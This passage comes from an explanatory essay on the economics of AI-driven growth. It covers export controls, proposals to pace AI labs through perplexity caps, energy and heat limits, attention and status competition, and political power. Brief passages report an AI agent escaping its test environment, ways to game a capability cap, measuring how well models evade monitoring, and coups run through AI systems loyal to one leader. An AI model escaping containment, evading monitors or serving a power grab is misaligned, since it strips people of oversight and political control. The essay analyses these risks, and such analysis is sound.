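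China has answered with its own export controls. Candelon and colleagues note that China refines about 99 percent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips and power electronics. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban about a year later. Such retaliation is negative-sum in the short run because both sides get fewer of the goods they wanted.

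American policy has also treated the lead in compute as something that can be partly traded for money. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A government that cared only about its share of the world's compute would refuse such a deal at any price, so the announcement suggests there is room to bargain, at least over chips that are no longer the newest. But a state that expects to lose its lead altogether may be more tempted to attack first.

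### An attempt to agree on limits

AI companies are in a similar contest with one another, and in 2026 several of their leaders said that it was moving too fast. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no company thought it could risk slowing down alone, which was also the problem for the households with the two houses. In September, Anthropic's chief executive also called for slower progress, so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

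On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, would let companies pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

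Altman and Brockman want to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested this measure a week earlier and published the company's own scores, acknowledging that they would show competitors where OpenAI stood (Pachocki, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

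Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's scores too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in perplexity. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

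凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to a proposed AI speed limit, says that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit based only on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

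Kaplan also expects companies under such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Similarly, after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the number of battleships, the major navies competed in building cruisers. Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

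A company could also make its model look less capable than it is by worsening its score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z. They think auditors would catch a trick this crude but might miss subtler ones.

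Larsen and colleagues are more worried about discoveries that companies make but do not use while the limit holds. If these would double a model's ability every year, a company that broke the agreement after three years could make its model eight times as capable, so the temptation to break it would grow each year. They still favour the proposal because it would provide more time and others could improve it, but they would like it to restrict research on training methods too.

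A common limit can also erase a company's lead. If one company's models are at 100 on some scale, another's are at 80 and the limit is 110, both can reach 110. If both companies instead slow down by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead and the follower has less reason to sign an agreement. They may agree anyway, because losing control of AI would harm both, whereas the navies of the 1920s mostly stood to save money by agreeing to limits.

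Companies have sometimes slowed down without an agreement. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks. So a company that fears an accident enough will give up some of its lead. But both pauses were short, and a rival can make up a few weeks more easily than a year.

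### Physical limits

The Earth physically limits how much energy machines can use. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. Data centres' electricity use is about 0.3 percent of that, so it could double eight times before it matched today's total. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 174,000 terawatts, and a little over half of it reaches the ground.

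Heat would become a problem well before people ran out of sunlight, because nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat. Today's energy use of about 20 terawatts comes to 0.04 watts per square metre when spread over the whole planet. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and would eventually warm the Earth by roughly 3°C. Energy use about 100 times today's would therefore cause similar warming, even if none of it came from fossil fuels.

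| Energy use | Multiple of today's | Doublings from today | Years at 20% annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by about 3°C | 100 | 6.6 | 25 |
| Equals all sunlight reaching the ground | About 5,000 | 12 | 47 |
| Equals all sunlight reaching the atmosphere | About 8,700 | 13 | 50 |

This calculation applies to nuclear and fusion power, which release heat that would not otherwise be there. Solar panels use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only where they are darker than the surface they cover. Over dark ocean they would add very little. A pale desert absorbs perhaps 65 percent of sunlight and a panel about 90 percent. If the panel turns 20 percent of the light into electricity, it adds 25 units of heat for every 20 units of electricity, so desert solar farms would not avoid the problem.

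Waste heat becomes a problem first at individual sites. A one-gigawatt data centre on four square kilometres gives off 250 watts per square metre, more than most places receive from the sun, averaged over day and night. Operators often remove this heat by evaporating water. Candelon and colleagues cite an estimate that data centres in Texas used 49 billion gallons of water in 2025 and that their yearly use could reach 399 billion gallons by 2030. Farms and households in a dry region may need the same water. Operators can use less water by cooling with air or in closed loops, but that usually takes more electricity.

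The limit on heat also matters for Restrepo's result. Restrepo mentions that the world's compute might one day reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, up from an estimated 10²¹ in early 2023. Earth's sunlight could not power anything close to that with ordinary chips. Today's best chips do roughly 2 trillion operations per joule, so 100 times present energy use would power about 4 × 10²⁷ operations a second. On the estimates Restrepo cites, 8 billion human brains together perform between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷. If a machine needed as much compute as a brain to do a person's work, labour's share would still be between 2 and 67 percent at that level of energy use.

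More efficient chips would lower that share. At the recent rate of improvement, chips can do ten times as much computation with the same energy after seven to nine years, though the IEA notes that these gains are slowing. If the gains stopped while energy use was at its limit, the supply of compute on Earth would be fixed, and one owner could run more machines only if others ran fewer. Each owner would also have a reason to exceed any agreed limit, because they would get all of the extra output while the whole planet shared the heat.

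## Attention and status

Human attention stays scarce because nobody has more than 24 hours in a day, however many chips and solar panels machines build. AI can produce songs, research papers and messages much faster than people can take them in, so competition for attention increases as output grows. Rank is also limited, because only one person can come first in a ranking, but people can choose which rankings they care about.

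### The limits of attention

The economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015), that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared this to a place with plenty of rabbits, which soon runs short of lettuce.

The supply of attention can grow a little. Someone who sleeps eight hours, works eight and spends three on chores and travel has five free hours. If machines took over the job, chores and driving, that person would have sixteen free hours, about three times as many. But this could happen only once, whereas an economy growing by 20 percent a year triples every six years. Forethought mentions medical treatments that might let people sleep less. Sleeping four hours instead of eight would add 25 percent to waking time.

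Attention is a rival good in nearly fixed supply. When singers compete for a given number of listening hours, each hour one singer gains is an hour that others lose. Listeners can still gain, because they get a better choice of songs for the same hours.

Simon also pointed out that most of the cost of information falls on the people who receive it. Suppose a company emails an advertisement to 1,000 people, and each takes ten seconds to delete it. Together they lose almost three hours, worth about 83 dollars at 30 dollars an hour. The company pays next to nothing, so sending the email is worthwhile even if it expects to earn only a dollar. Attention poses the same problem as fish in the open sea, since it is rival but hard to keep others from using.

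### Too many papers and too many songs

Researchers share papers on the website arXiv, usually before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The papers from September 2026 also led to almost 9,000 support requests, more than one for every five papers.

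Volunteers moderate arXiv. Boboris explains that writing a paper used to take so long that moderators had to restrain only the few people who submitted far more than everyone else. On October 1, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap doesn't limit how many people submit, so the total can keep growing as AI helps more people write papers. One month of data is not enough to determine how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

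Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has set the flow of papers by how much time its volunteers have rather than by how much science people are doing. A researcher whose AI agents run analyses overnight may well have more than two good results a month. The criticism is fair, since the rule treats good and bad papers alike, but dropping the rule would not give anyone more time to read. If the number of papers doubles and scientists spend the same hours reading, the average paper gets half as much of their time.

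The increase in music has been larger. The streaming service Deezer received 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and 75,000 in April 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75000 AI generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October the number was nearly 90,000, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. At three minutes each, one day's AI tracks would take six months to play without a break. But AI tracks account for 1 to 3 percent of streams, the same range as in April.

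Even those figures overstate how much people listen to AI tracks. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which typically means that someone programmed a computer to play the tracks repeatedly to collect royalties. At that rate, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams. The fraud doesn't draw attention away from human musicians, but it can reduce their income, because streaming services commonly divide a pool of revenue according to the number of streams. Deezer excludes the fake streams it detects from royalty payments.

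Deezer's own rules probably explain part of the low figure, since the company keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists. Listeners could hardly avoid these tracks by ear, because 97 percent of people in a 2025 survey that Deezer commissioned failed to tell two AI songs from a human one. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that about 57 percent of the over 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists had none, and 41 percent said they would like to filter out AI music. One track is not many, but human musicians seem to owe some of their audience to filters and labels.

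### Whether AI assistants would help

An AI assistant could also filter information for an individual by reading everything addressed to them. Simon's test for such systems is that they save attention only if they take in more information than they put out.

Suppose an office worker gets 100 messages a day and spends a minute on each. An assistant passes on the ten most important and summarises the rest in a text that takes five minutes to read. The worker then spends 15 minutes instead of 100. If AI lets the senders write ten times as many messages, the assistant can still pass on ten. But if the assistant also writes 100 replies to people who have no assistants, those people spend a total of 100 minutes on them, which is more than the 85 minutes the worker saves.

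The senders still have only ten places to compete for, but they will try to influence the assistant instead of the worker. Forethought's list of contest goods includes marketing aimed at AI systems that choose products. If the places are worth as much as before, the Tullock formula implies that the senders will spend as much on them. The worker may still be better off, because an assistant can compare a thousand offers on their merits and need not be swayed by a bright picture. But the company that runs the assistant could sell the places to senders, including politicians looking for votes, as search engines sell advertisements, and collect a scarcity rent on its users' attention.

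How much human attention an AI assistant can replace depends on why someone wants it. If a hospital needs a scan read, it can use a machine that reads scans as well as a person does, so this kind of attention becomes a reproducible good. But a machine's attention doesn't help a singer who wants a human audience or a child who wants a parent to watch.

For some tasks, people let a machine do the work but want to be sure it was done properly. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the time people have for checking will limit how much value they get from AI. They think chatbots and image generators caught on early because users could check the results within seconds, which is impossible for a long project. A second AI can check the first, but both may overlook the same errors. Suppose an AI makes ten errors and a second AI catches 90% of the errors it can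 recognise. If it can recognise all ten, one gets through on average. If neither AI can recognise five of them, those five get through, plus an average of 0.5 of the others.

Catalini and colleagues also expect experts' attention to become scarcer, because people learn to check work by doing routine tasks early in their careers, and AI is taking over those tasks. Their argument is weaker for work that a simple program can check, such as a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and stronger for work such as a school curriculum, where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

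### How better entertainment makes everything else cost more

Time limits what people can enjoy as well as what they can read or check. In 1965, the economist Gary Becker pointed out that the main cost of an activity is often the time it takes. For someone who values an hour at 30 dollars, a three-hour concert with a 40-dollar ticket costs 130 dollars in all. If the same person could have spent those hours on something worth 100 dollars an hour, the total rises to 340 dollars at the same ticket price.

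Trammell uses this idea against the view that people will keep paying for human performers. In the Forethought essay, a person divides a fixed amount of time between machine-made experiences and human ones:

u = (1 − L) · N(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + L

Here L is the fraction of time that a person spends on human experiences, K is the quantity of machine-made goods, and N is their quality. Each unit of time moved from machines to humans changes well-being by 1 − N(1 − e⁻ᴷ). If K is 3 and N is 0.5, this is positive, so the person spends all their time on human experiences. If N rises to 2, it becomes negative, so the person spends no time on human experiences.

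A performer could not win this person back by charging less, since even a free concert would take too much time. Trammell compares this to travel on horseback, which is so slow and bumpy that hardly anybody would go back to it even if it were free. Appetite, physical stamina and space in the house are limited too. For example, someone who eats a meal cooked by a person has no room for a better one cooked by a machine. Forethought also cites Yanagimoto's suggestion that people have fewer children partly because the alternatives keep improving, while raising a child is about as much fun as ever.

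The result is all or nothing only because each hour with a human is assumed to add the same value. If the first hour with a friend is worth far more than the tenth, people will keep some time for friends however good the machines get. They would also have more free time if machines did their jobs. Trammell's argument therefore applies best to human services that machines can closely replicate, such as taxi rides, and less well to friendship.

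### What people say they would give up for rank

Greater wealth can also leave people dissatisfied if they mainly want more than others have. *Is more always better?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 1998) describes an American survey that tried to measure how common this is. The researchers asked 257 staff, faculty and students at a school of public health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, respondents would earn 50,000 dollars a year and others 25,000; in the other, respondents would earn 100,000 and others 200,000. According to Harvard Magazine's *Mansion on the Wrong Side of Town*, 48 percent chose the lower income, which was higher than everyone else's. When the choice was about holidays, 85 percent preferred more weeks even if others had more still.

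Other surveys followed, and Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes the results of several, including one of a random sample of Swedes by Carlsson and colleagues. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to a much larger group in Germany. The surveys agree fairly well on which goods people judge by comparison:

| Survey | Respondents | More positional | Less positional |
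|---|---|---|---|
| Solnick and Hemenway, 1998 | 257 at an American school of public health | Looks, intelligence | Holidays |
| Carlsson and colleagues, 2007 | 335 Swedes | Income, cars | Leisure, car safety |
| Behringer and colleagues, 2024 | 1,552 Germans | Income, a child's IQ | Leisure, debt |

Fewer people chose rank in Germany than in the American survey, even though they had to give up less for it. Behringer and colleagues asked respondents to choose between 3,000 euros a month where others get 2,000 and 4,000 where others get 6,000, and 32.8 percent took the smaller amount. The share choosing rank was 25.3 percent for leisure and 16.4 percent for debt. The figures are hard to compare with the American ones because the German respondents could also say that they had no preference. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose rank than the option that was better in absolute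 terms. Respondents may have been thinking of the job market, where it helps to be cleverer than the other applicants.

A simple formula helps to work out what these answers mean for growth. Let a person's satisfaction with an income be

x / Xʷ

where x is the person's income, X is what others earn, and w is a number between 0 and 1. If w is 0, only the amount matters, and if w is 1, only the ratio does. Someone who finds the two American worlds equally good has a w of one third, because 50/25ʷ then equals 100/200ʷ. For the German question, the dividing line is about 0.26. Those who chose rank have a higher w.

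If w is one third and everyone's income rises tenfold, each person gains as much as if their own income had risen 4.6-fold and nobody else's had changed. Growth that everyone shares is therefore still well worth having, but unequal growth may not be. In the opening example, A's wealth rose from 50 units to 100 while B's rose from 50 to 900. If A compares only with B, A ends up less satisfied whenever w is above 0.24. That would include everyone who chose the higher rank in either survey, if they answered sincerely.

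### Whether they mean it

People who answer a hypothetical question don't have to live with their choice. For *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*, Greene and Nelson (2007) ran their own surveys and found that the answers depend on how the questions are set up and on what respondents know. They argue that people's actual choices show an interest in real income, not relative income. Overcoming Bias suggests looking at migration. Millions of people move to richer countries, where they earn more but often start near the bottom, so they seem to care more about how much they earn than about their rank. But some may still compare themselves with the people they left behind.

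To test whether the answers reflect comparison, Behringer and colleagues asked respondents how often they compare themselves with others. Those who did so more often were more likely to choose rank for every item except debt. After the researchers accounted for other possible influences, such as work ethic, these links remained statistically significant for all items but leisure. People who were satisfied with their income were also somewhat more likely to choose the higher income rank. If this is because they already have enough to live on, growth could make comparisons matter more, though a single survey can't show that.

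Evidence from real pay is stronger. In 2012, the economist David Card and colleagues published an experiment in which they told some University of California employees about a website listing their colleagues' salaries. Employees who earned less than the median for their kind of job became less satisfied, while those who earned more did not become more satisfied. The information therefore lowered satisfaction overall, although nobody's pay had changed.

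Evidence about neighbours is mixed. According to Kudrna (2023), in *Reference Groups and Relative Effects on Well-Being*, Erzo Luttmer found that people with richer neighbours are less happy, but Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone found no such harm from higher regional incomes. Rich neighbours can also benefit people, for example by paying for better parks. Kudrna ran nearly 800 statistical models on data from over 30,000 British and American adults, with more than 300 measures of the people they might compare themselves with. Neighbours in general made no consistent difference. Well-being was more consistently linked with people's rank in wealth, comparisons with others of a similar age in the same area, and people's impressions of where they stand in society.

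How people feel about AI-driven growth depends a great deal on whom they compare themselves with. If they mainly compare themselves with colleagues and people their own age nearby, a few enormous fortunes on another continent may not bother them much. If they compare themselves with society as a whole, those fortunes could make them feel poorer even as their own incomes rise. Kudrna finds some support for both, but the study shows which comparisons correlate with well-being, not which ones affect it.

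### Has growth made people happier?

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that rich people are happier than poor people in the same country, yet average happiness hardly changes as the country gets richer. Incomes in Japan grew several-fold between 1960 and the late 1980s, but the Japanese reported being no happier. Easterlin explained this by arguing that only relative income matters, which would mean w = 1 in the formula above. Frank points out in *The Easterlin Paradox Revisited* that, if so, someone in the middle of the distribution would not care whether they earned 50,000 dollars or 5 million.

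Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008 with much more data. They found that happiness rises with average income over time and that richer countries are happier. Early surveys were too few to detect the trend reliably, because growth of 2 percent a year raises incomes by only about 80 percent in thirty years, which is small compared with the gap between rich and poor within one country. They also suggested that relative income might not matter at all.

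Frank accepts the first finding and rejects the suggestion. Happiness surveys can miss real gains. If medicine added ten healthy years to the average life, a 45-year-old might rate life these days the same as before but would still value the extra years. Failing to detect an effect of relative income also doesn't prove that there is none. As a volunteer teacher in Nepal, Frank was proud of a two-room house without plumbing or electricity that would have embarrassed any teacher in an American city. Frank also points out that pay differs surprisingly little among colleagues, as if the best workers accepted less money in return for being near the top. Employers might have other reasons, such as not knowing exactly who produced what.

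On this evidence, w is probably between 0 and 1 for most people. The data on growth and happiness also come from economies where incomes took decades to double and most people shared in the gains.

### Wanting what others cannot have

Some experiments suggest that people value exclusion for its own sake. Imas describes one with Kristóf Madarász in which participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that the researchers would randomly exclude some people from buying it. Participants were anonymous, so they were not trying to impress anyone, and because the exclusion was random, they could not infer anything about the product's quality from it.

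This gives sellers a reason to keep goods scarce. Suppose 100 people would each pay 10 dollars for a mug that costs 4 dollars to make. Selling to all of them earns a profit of 600 dollars. If shutting out half of them doubles what the others will pay, the seller makes 800 dollars from 50 mugs, and 50 people who wanted one go without. If machines made mugs almost for free, both plans would earn about 1,000 dollars. The seller would then gain nothing by excluding half the buyers, but could still gain by excluding fewer if that raised the price nearly as much.

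Imas and Graelin Mandel tested whether it matters who made a good by having people bid for art prints described as either the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print and 21 percent to that of an AI-generated one. Imas concludes that people see anything AI helped to make as easy to reproduce, whatever the seller says about the number of copies.

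Imas takes this as a reason to expect lasting demand for human work, and that may be right for art. But even the AI print gained a fifth of its value from being the only copy, so buyers who want exclusivity do not necessarily need a human maker. They could also buy old paintings or houses by the water, which machines cannot reproduce.

### Climbing different ladders

In any one ranking, a person can rise only if someone else falls, but people need not all care about the same ranking. In *Polycentric status contests* (2026), the economist Vlad Tarko argues that markets tend to break up the most harmful status hierarchies into several competing ones, while governments often prop up a single hierarchy.

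How much it helps to have more status rankings depends on whether people split up among them or each take part in several. In a single ranking of 100 people, ten are in the top tenth. If they split into ten towns of ten, each with its own ranking, ten people come first instead of one, but there are still only ten in the top tenth. If all 100 instead take part in ten rankings, such as chess, running and cooking, and success in one is unrelated to success in another, about 65 will be in the top tenth of at least one. The number is lower if the same people tend to be good at everything.

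Each of the ten rankings is still constant-sum, but people gain because the runner can care about running and the chess player about chess, so both are proud of their position. Drissen makes this distinction between the number of places and their value to the people who hold them.

Splitting a contest into smaller ones can also reduce waste. If ten equal players compete for one prize worth 100, with r at 1 in the Tullock formula, they together use up 90 percent of its value. If they divide into five pairs that each compete for a prize worth 20, they use up 50 percent, and each player's expected gain rises from 1 to 5. Tarko also expects markets to turn some harmful competitions into ones that benefit other people. Scientists who race to be first with a vaccine can't all win, but everyone gets the vaccine, whereas the neighbours of a medieval tower got nothing from it.

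These are predictions from a model, and markets sometimes work the other way. Recorded music, for example, put each town's best singer in competition with the best in the world. A new ranking also confers status only if people care about it. If ten sports share the audience that one used to have, there are ten champions, but on average each gets a tenth of the attention. Status that depends on the respect of a few friends or fellow enthusiasts is therefore much easier to multiply than fame.

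### Competing through wealth

The richest people may keep competing over wealth rather than seek status in another ranking. Trammell expects them at first to bid for things in limited supply, as many do today. But they can also gain status by owning something impressive that produces income. People already accept lower returns to own sports teams, racehorses and newspapers, and Trammell thinks similar motives played a part when Elon Musk bought Twitter and when Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin. In the purest case, the richest compete just to have the largest fortune.

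Those who compete in this way will own a growing share of total wealth. Suppose two people each have 100 units of wealth that earn 10 percent a year. One spends half the earnings on monuments and parties, and the other reinvests everything. After 50 years, the first has about 1,150 units and the second about 11,700, or 91 percent of what they own together. The habits of today's rich, who spend a lot on human services, may therefore be a poor guide to what the owners of the largest fortunes will eventually buy.

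Competing through investment is less wasteful than building towers, because it leaves behind factories and power plants that can make goods cheaper for everyone. But unlike the demand for goods such as mugs, the owners' desire for more wealth would have no natural end, because someone who wants to be the richest person in the world needs more whenever a rival gets more.

Someone who cares only about rank can also get ahead by making a rival poorer. If A has 100 units and B has 110, A can overtake B by earning 11 more or by causing B to lose 11, and will choose whichever is easier. Theft and sabotage are illegal, but anyone may lobby for a tax or a safety rule that hurts a competitor more. The race for the largest fortune therefore gives the very rich another reason to want influence over the government.

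## Political control

People who are not very rich also have reasons to want influence over a government, because it decides who pays taxes, who goes to prison and who commands the army. Economic growth does not give a country a second government. But people can share control of a government in ways they cannot share first place in a ranking, so how much one side loses when another gains depends on the rules.

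### Power to and power over

The word "power" has two meanings. "Power to" is the ability to achieve one's own ends, such as travelling or recovering from an illness, and growth can give everyone more of it at once. "Power over" is the ability to make other people do what they would not otherwise do. Pagano counts power as a positional good because power over others requires somebody who obeys.

*Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* (Read 2011) reviews a long dispute about whether one party's gain in power must be another's loss. Both sides can cite Thomas Hobbes. *Leviathan* (1651) defines a person's power as "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", without mentioning a rival. In another book, Hobbes wrote that when people are in conflict, equal powers cancel out and only the excess of one over the other counts. The two views are compatible if conflict depends on circumstances.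 A neighbour's strength is a danger where nobody enforces laws, but under reliable laws a neighbour can often grow stronger without making anyone else weaker.

The sociologist Talcott Parsons compared power to bank credit. Just as a bank can lend more when depositors trust it, a government can do more when citizens obey it without force. Read accepts that power can grow this way, but objects that Parsons never explains who gets the added power. Michael Mann, another sociologist, used Parsons's idea to describe the first states, in places such as Egypt and Mesopotamia. These states could do far more than any village, but Mann thinks most of their inhabitants were worse off because they could no longer leave.

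Voting rules show more precisely what is constant and what is not. Suppose three people decide a series of yes-or-no questions, and each is equally likely to favour either answer.

| Who decides | Chance that a person's vote settles the matter | How often a person gets the outcome they want |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | Ruler 100%, others 0% | Ruler 100%, others 50% |
| The majority | 50% each | 75% each |
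| All three must agree to a change | 25% each | 62.5% each |

The total of the last column depends on the rule. It is 200 percent under a ruler, 225 under majority rule and 187.5 if everyone has a veto. A veto lets each person block any change, but someone who wants a change has only a one-in-four chance of getting it. Majority rule has the highest total, though a ruler would still lose by introducing it. Under any rule, if two people want opposite answers to the same question, only one can get their way.

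Limits on rulers can also increase what they can do. A court that stops a government from seizing property reduces the government's power over owners, but people may then be more willing to lend to the government. After Parliament gained control over the English crown's finances in 1688–89, the government borrowed far more, and the interest rate it paid fell from as much as 14 percent in the early 1690s to about 3 percent in the 1730s.

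Federalism divides control by subject or by place. Suppose two regions each gain 10 points from running their own schools and 2 points from running the other's. If a central government runs both school systems and each region has an even chance of controlling that government, each region gains 6 points on average. If each region runs its own schools, both gain 10.

Command of an army is much harder to divide. Two commanders who disagree during a battle cannot both be obeyed, and whoever controls the only army can ignore the courts and take over the regions. A legislature can share control in slower ways, such as voting on the military budget each year. Read cites the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that in war whatever is good for one side is equally bad for the other. But this claim about war makes all political power constant-sum only if all of it depends on who would win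 a fight.

### Why losers accept defeat

Elections give one side temporary control of the government. Mark Haugaard argues, in work that Read takes up, that losers accept the result because the rules protect their chance of winning next time. Both sides therefore have an interest in keeping the rules, though a minority that loses every time has less of one.

Przeworski argues in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* that for elections to last, winners and losers must both expect more from continuing with them than from violent conflict. Suppose the winner of an election gets 70 units during its term and the loser 30, and every later election is a coin toss. Either side could instead start a fight, with an even chance of ruling for good and taking all 100 units each term. If the fighting permanently destroys a fifth of output, each side can expect an average of 40 units a term from it.

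A losing party that accepts defeat gets 30 units in this term and an average of 50 in each later term. Accepting defeat is better than fighting if the party looks at least three terms ahead. If the winner could take all 100 units, the loser would have to look at least six terms ahead. If the winner could also rig every later election, accepting defeat would never be better than fighting. Rights and local government protect what the loser has now, while fixed terms of office give it another chance to win. Control becomes all-or-nothing when the winner can abolish all of these.

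### The argument that automation concentrates control

Growth might undermine these arrangements if machines did the work. The argument is that rulers have had to consider people's wishes because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that people would lose their influence because AI would remove this need.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument for the economy and culture as well as the state. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people staff them at every level. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can use their judgement when a rule would be cruel. Replacing them with machines would remove these checks even if nobody planned to seize power. People might become richer while losing influence, like A in the opening example, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy.

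Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is about deliberate seizures of power. Today even dictators rely on many other people, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader whose army and administration consisted of AI systems loyal only to that leader would not need those people. Forethought thinks such a coup could happen even in established democracies, though only with AI far more capable than what existed in early 2025.

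There is good evidence that rulers have needed people, but this need has not always led to political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that states expanded schooling and voting rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. They also point to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But the Soviet Union, which needed workers and soldiers as much as any country did, provided schools and clinics without free elections. Rulers' need for people therefore seems to explain schooling and health care better than it explains voting rights.

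Whether AI removes rulers' need for their citizens depends on how far automation goes. Even in the extreme scenario for 2030 discussed earlier, workers receive 45 percent of income, so governments could not ignore them as taxpayers. Automating most military and police jobs would matter sooner than automating most jobs in a civilian occupation such as hairdressing. Rulers would also depend on whoever supplies their chips, power and software, which would spread influence more widely if there were many suppliers rather than one.

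The weakest step is the claim that people lose influence once rulers no longer need their work. Most Americans over 65 have no paid job, yet about a third of federal spending goes to Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve them. They get this spending largely by voting. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. These cases suggest that established institutions can protect people whose labour the state does not need. But retired Americans live in a state that still depends on working citizens, and Norway still taxes wages, so neither case shows what would happen if almost nobody worked.

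Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out resistance. Every feedback loop in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario makes the problem worse, but people who saw their influence shrinking would probably organise against it. Rising incomes might help them. Debowicz, Dickson and colleagues (2023) model citizens who divide their time between work and political activism. In poor countries, higher wages reduce liberties by drawing people away from activism, but in wealthy countries liberties rise with income. If machines did the work, people would also have much more time for politics.

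Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to counter resistance by using their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a conflict, but not to expect the people who organise to win it.

### How Europeans got the vote

Poor people's influence in the past came partly from their ability to revolt. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poor people the vote because they feared revolution, even though the new voters would then tax them. The elites could not prevent a revolution by promising to share their wealth, because they could break the promise once the danger had passed. The vote solved this commitment problem by letting poor people set taxes themselves.

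In a numerical version of their model, 80 percent of people are poor and earn 50 a year, while the rich earn 300. The highest workable tax is 40 percent, and the government divides the revenue equally among everyone. At that rate, a poor person has 70 and a rich person has 220. A revolution would destroy half the economy and give the rest to the poor, who would have 62.5 each from then on.

The poor can revolt only in some years, for example during a slump that brings crowds onto the streets. If the rich keep political power, they share their income only in those years. If the poor can revolt one year in five, they average 54 a year without the vote. That is less than the 62.5 they would average by revolting, so they revolt unless they get the vote. If they can revolt four years in five, they average 66 without the vote, and the rich can keep power by sharing in those years. Acemoglu and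 Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, got a welfare state long before it got full democracy in 1919.

In 1831, after years of riots in Britain, the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that his reform aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The next large reform, in 1867, followed an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and it raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed, especially to votes for women. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) goes further, with a model in which ruling elites adopt elections to share power among themselves, without any threat of rebellion.

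In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, poor people's influence comes from their ability to revolt rather than from demand for their work. Automation would therefore affect their influence mainly by changing the threat of revolt. If surveillance and robot soldiers cut what the poor could gain by revolution from 62.5 to less than 50, the rich would no longer have to share anything. But if a revolution remained possible, greater inequality would make it more attractive.

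This model assumes that nobody can take the vote away again, so it cannot show whether existing democracies would survive. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2000) drops that assumption. Because democracy redistributes income, it gives the rich a reason to support a coup. In the example, each rich person would gain 80 a year by ending redistribution. If the poor lost their wages and the rich received all income, 500 each, the same tax would leave each poor person with 40 and each rich person with 340. A coup would then gain each rich person 160 a year. The poor would also prefer a revolution to voting, unless the tax rose to at least 62.5 percent.

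### The power to disrupt

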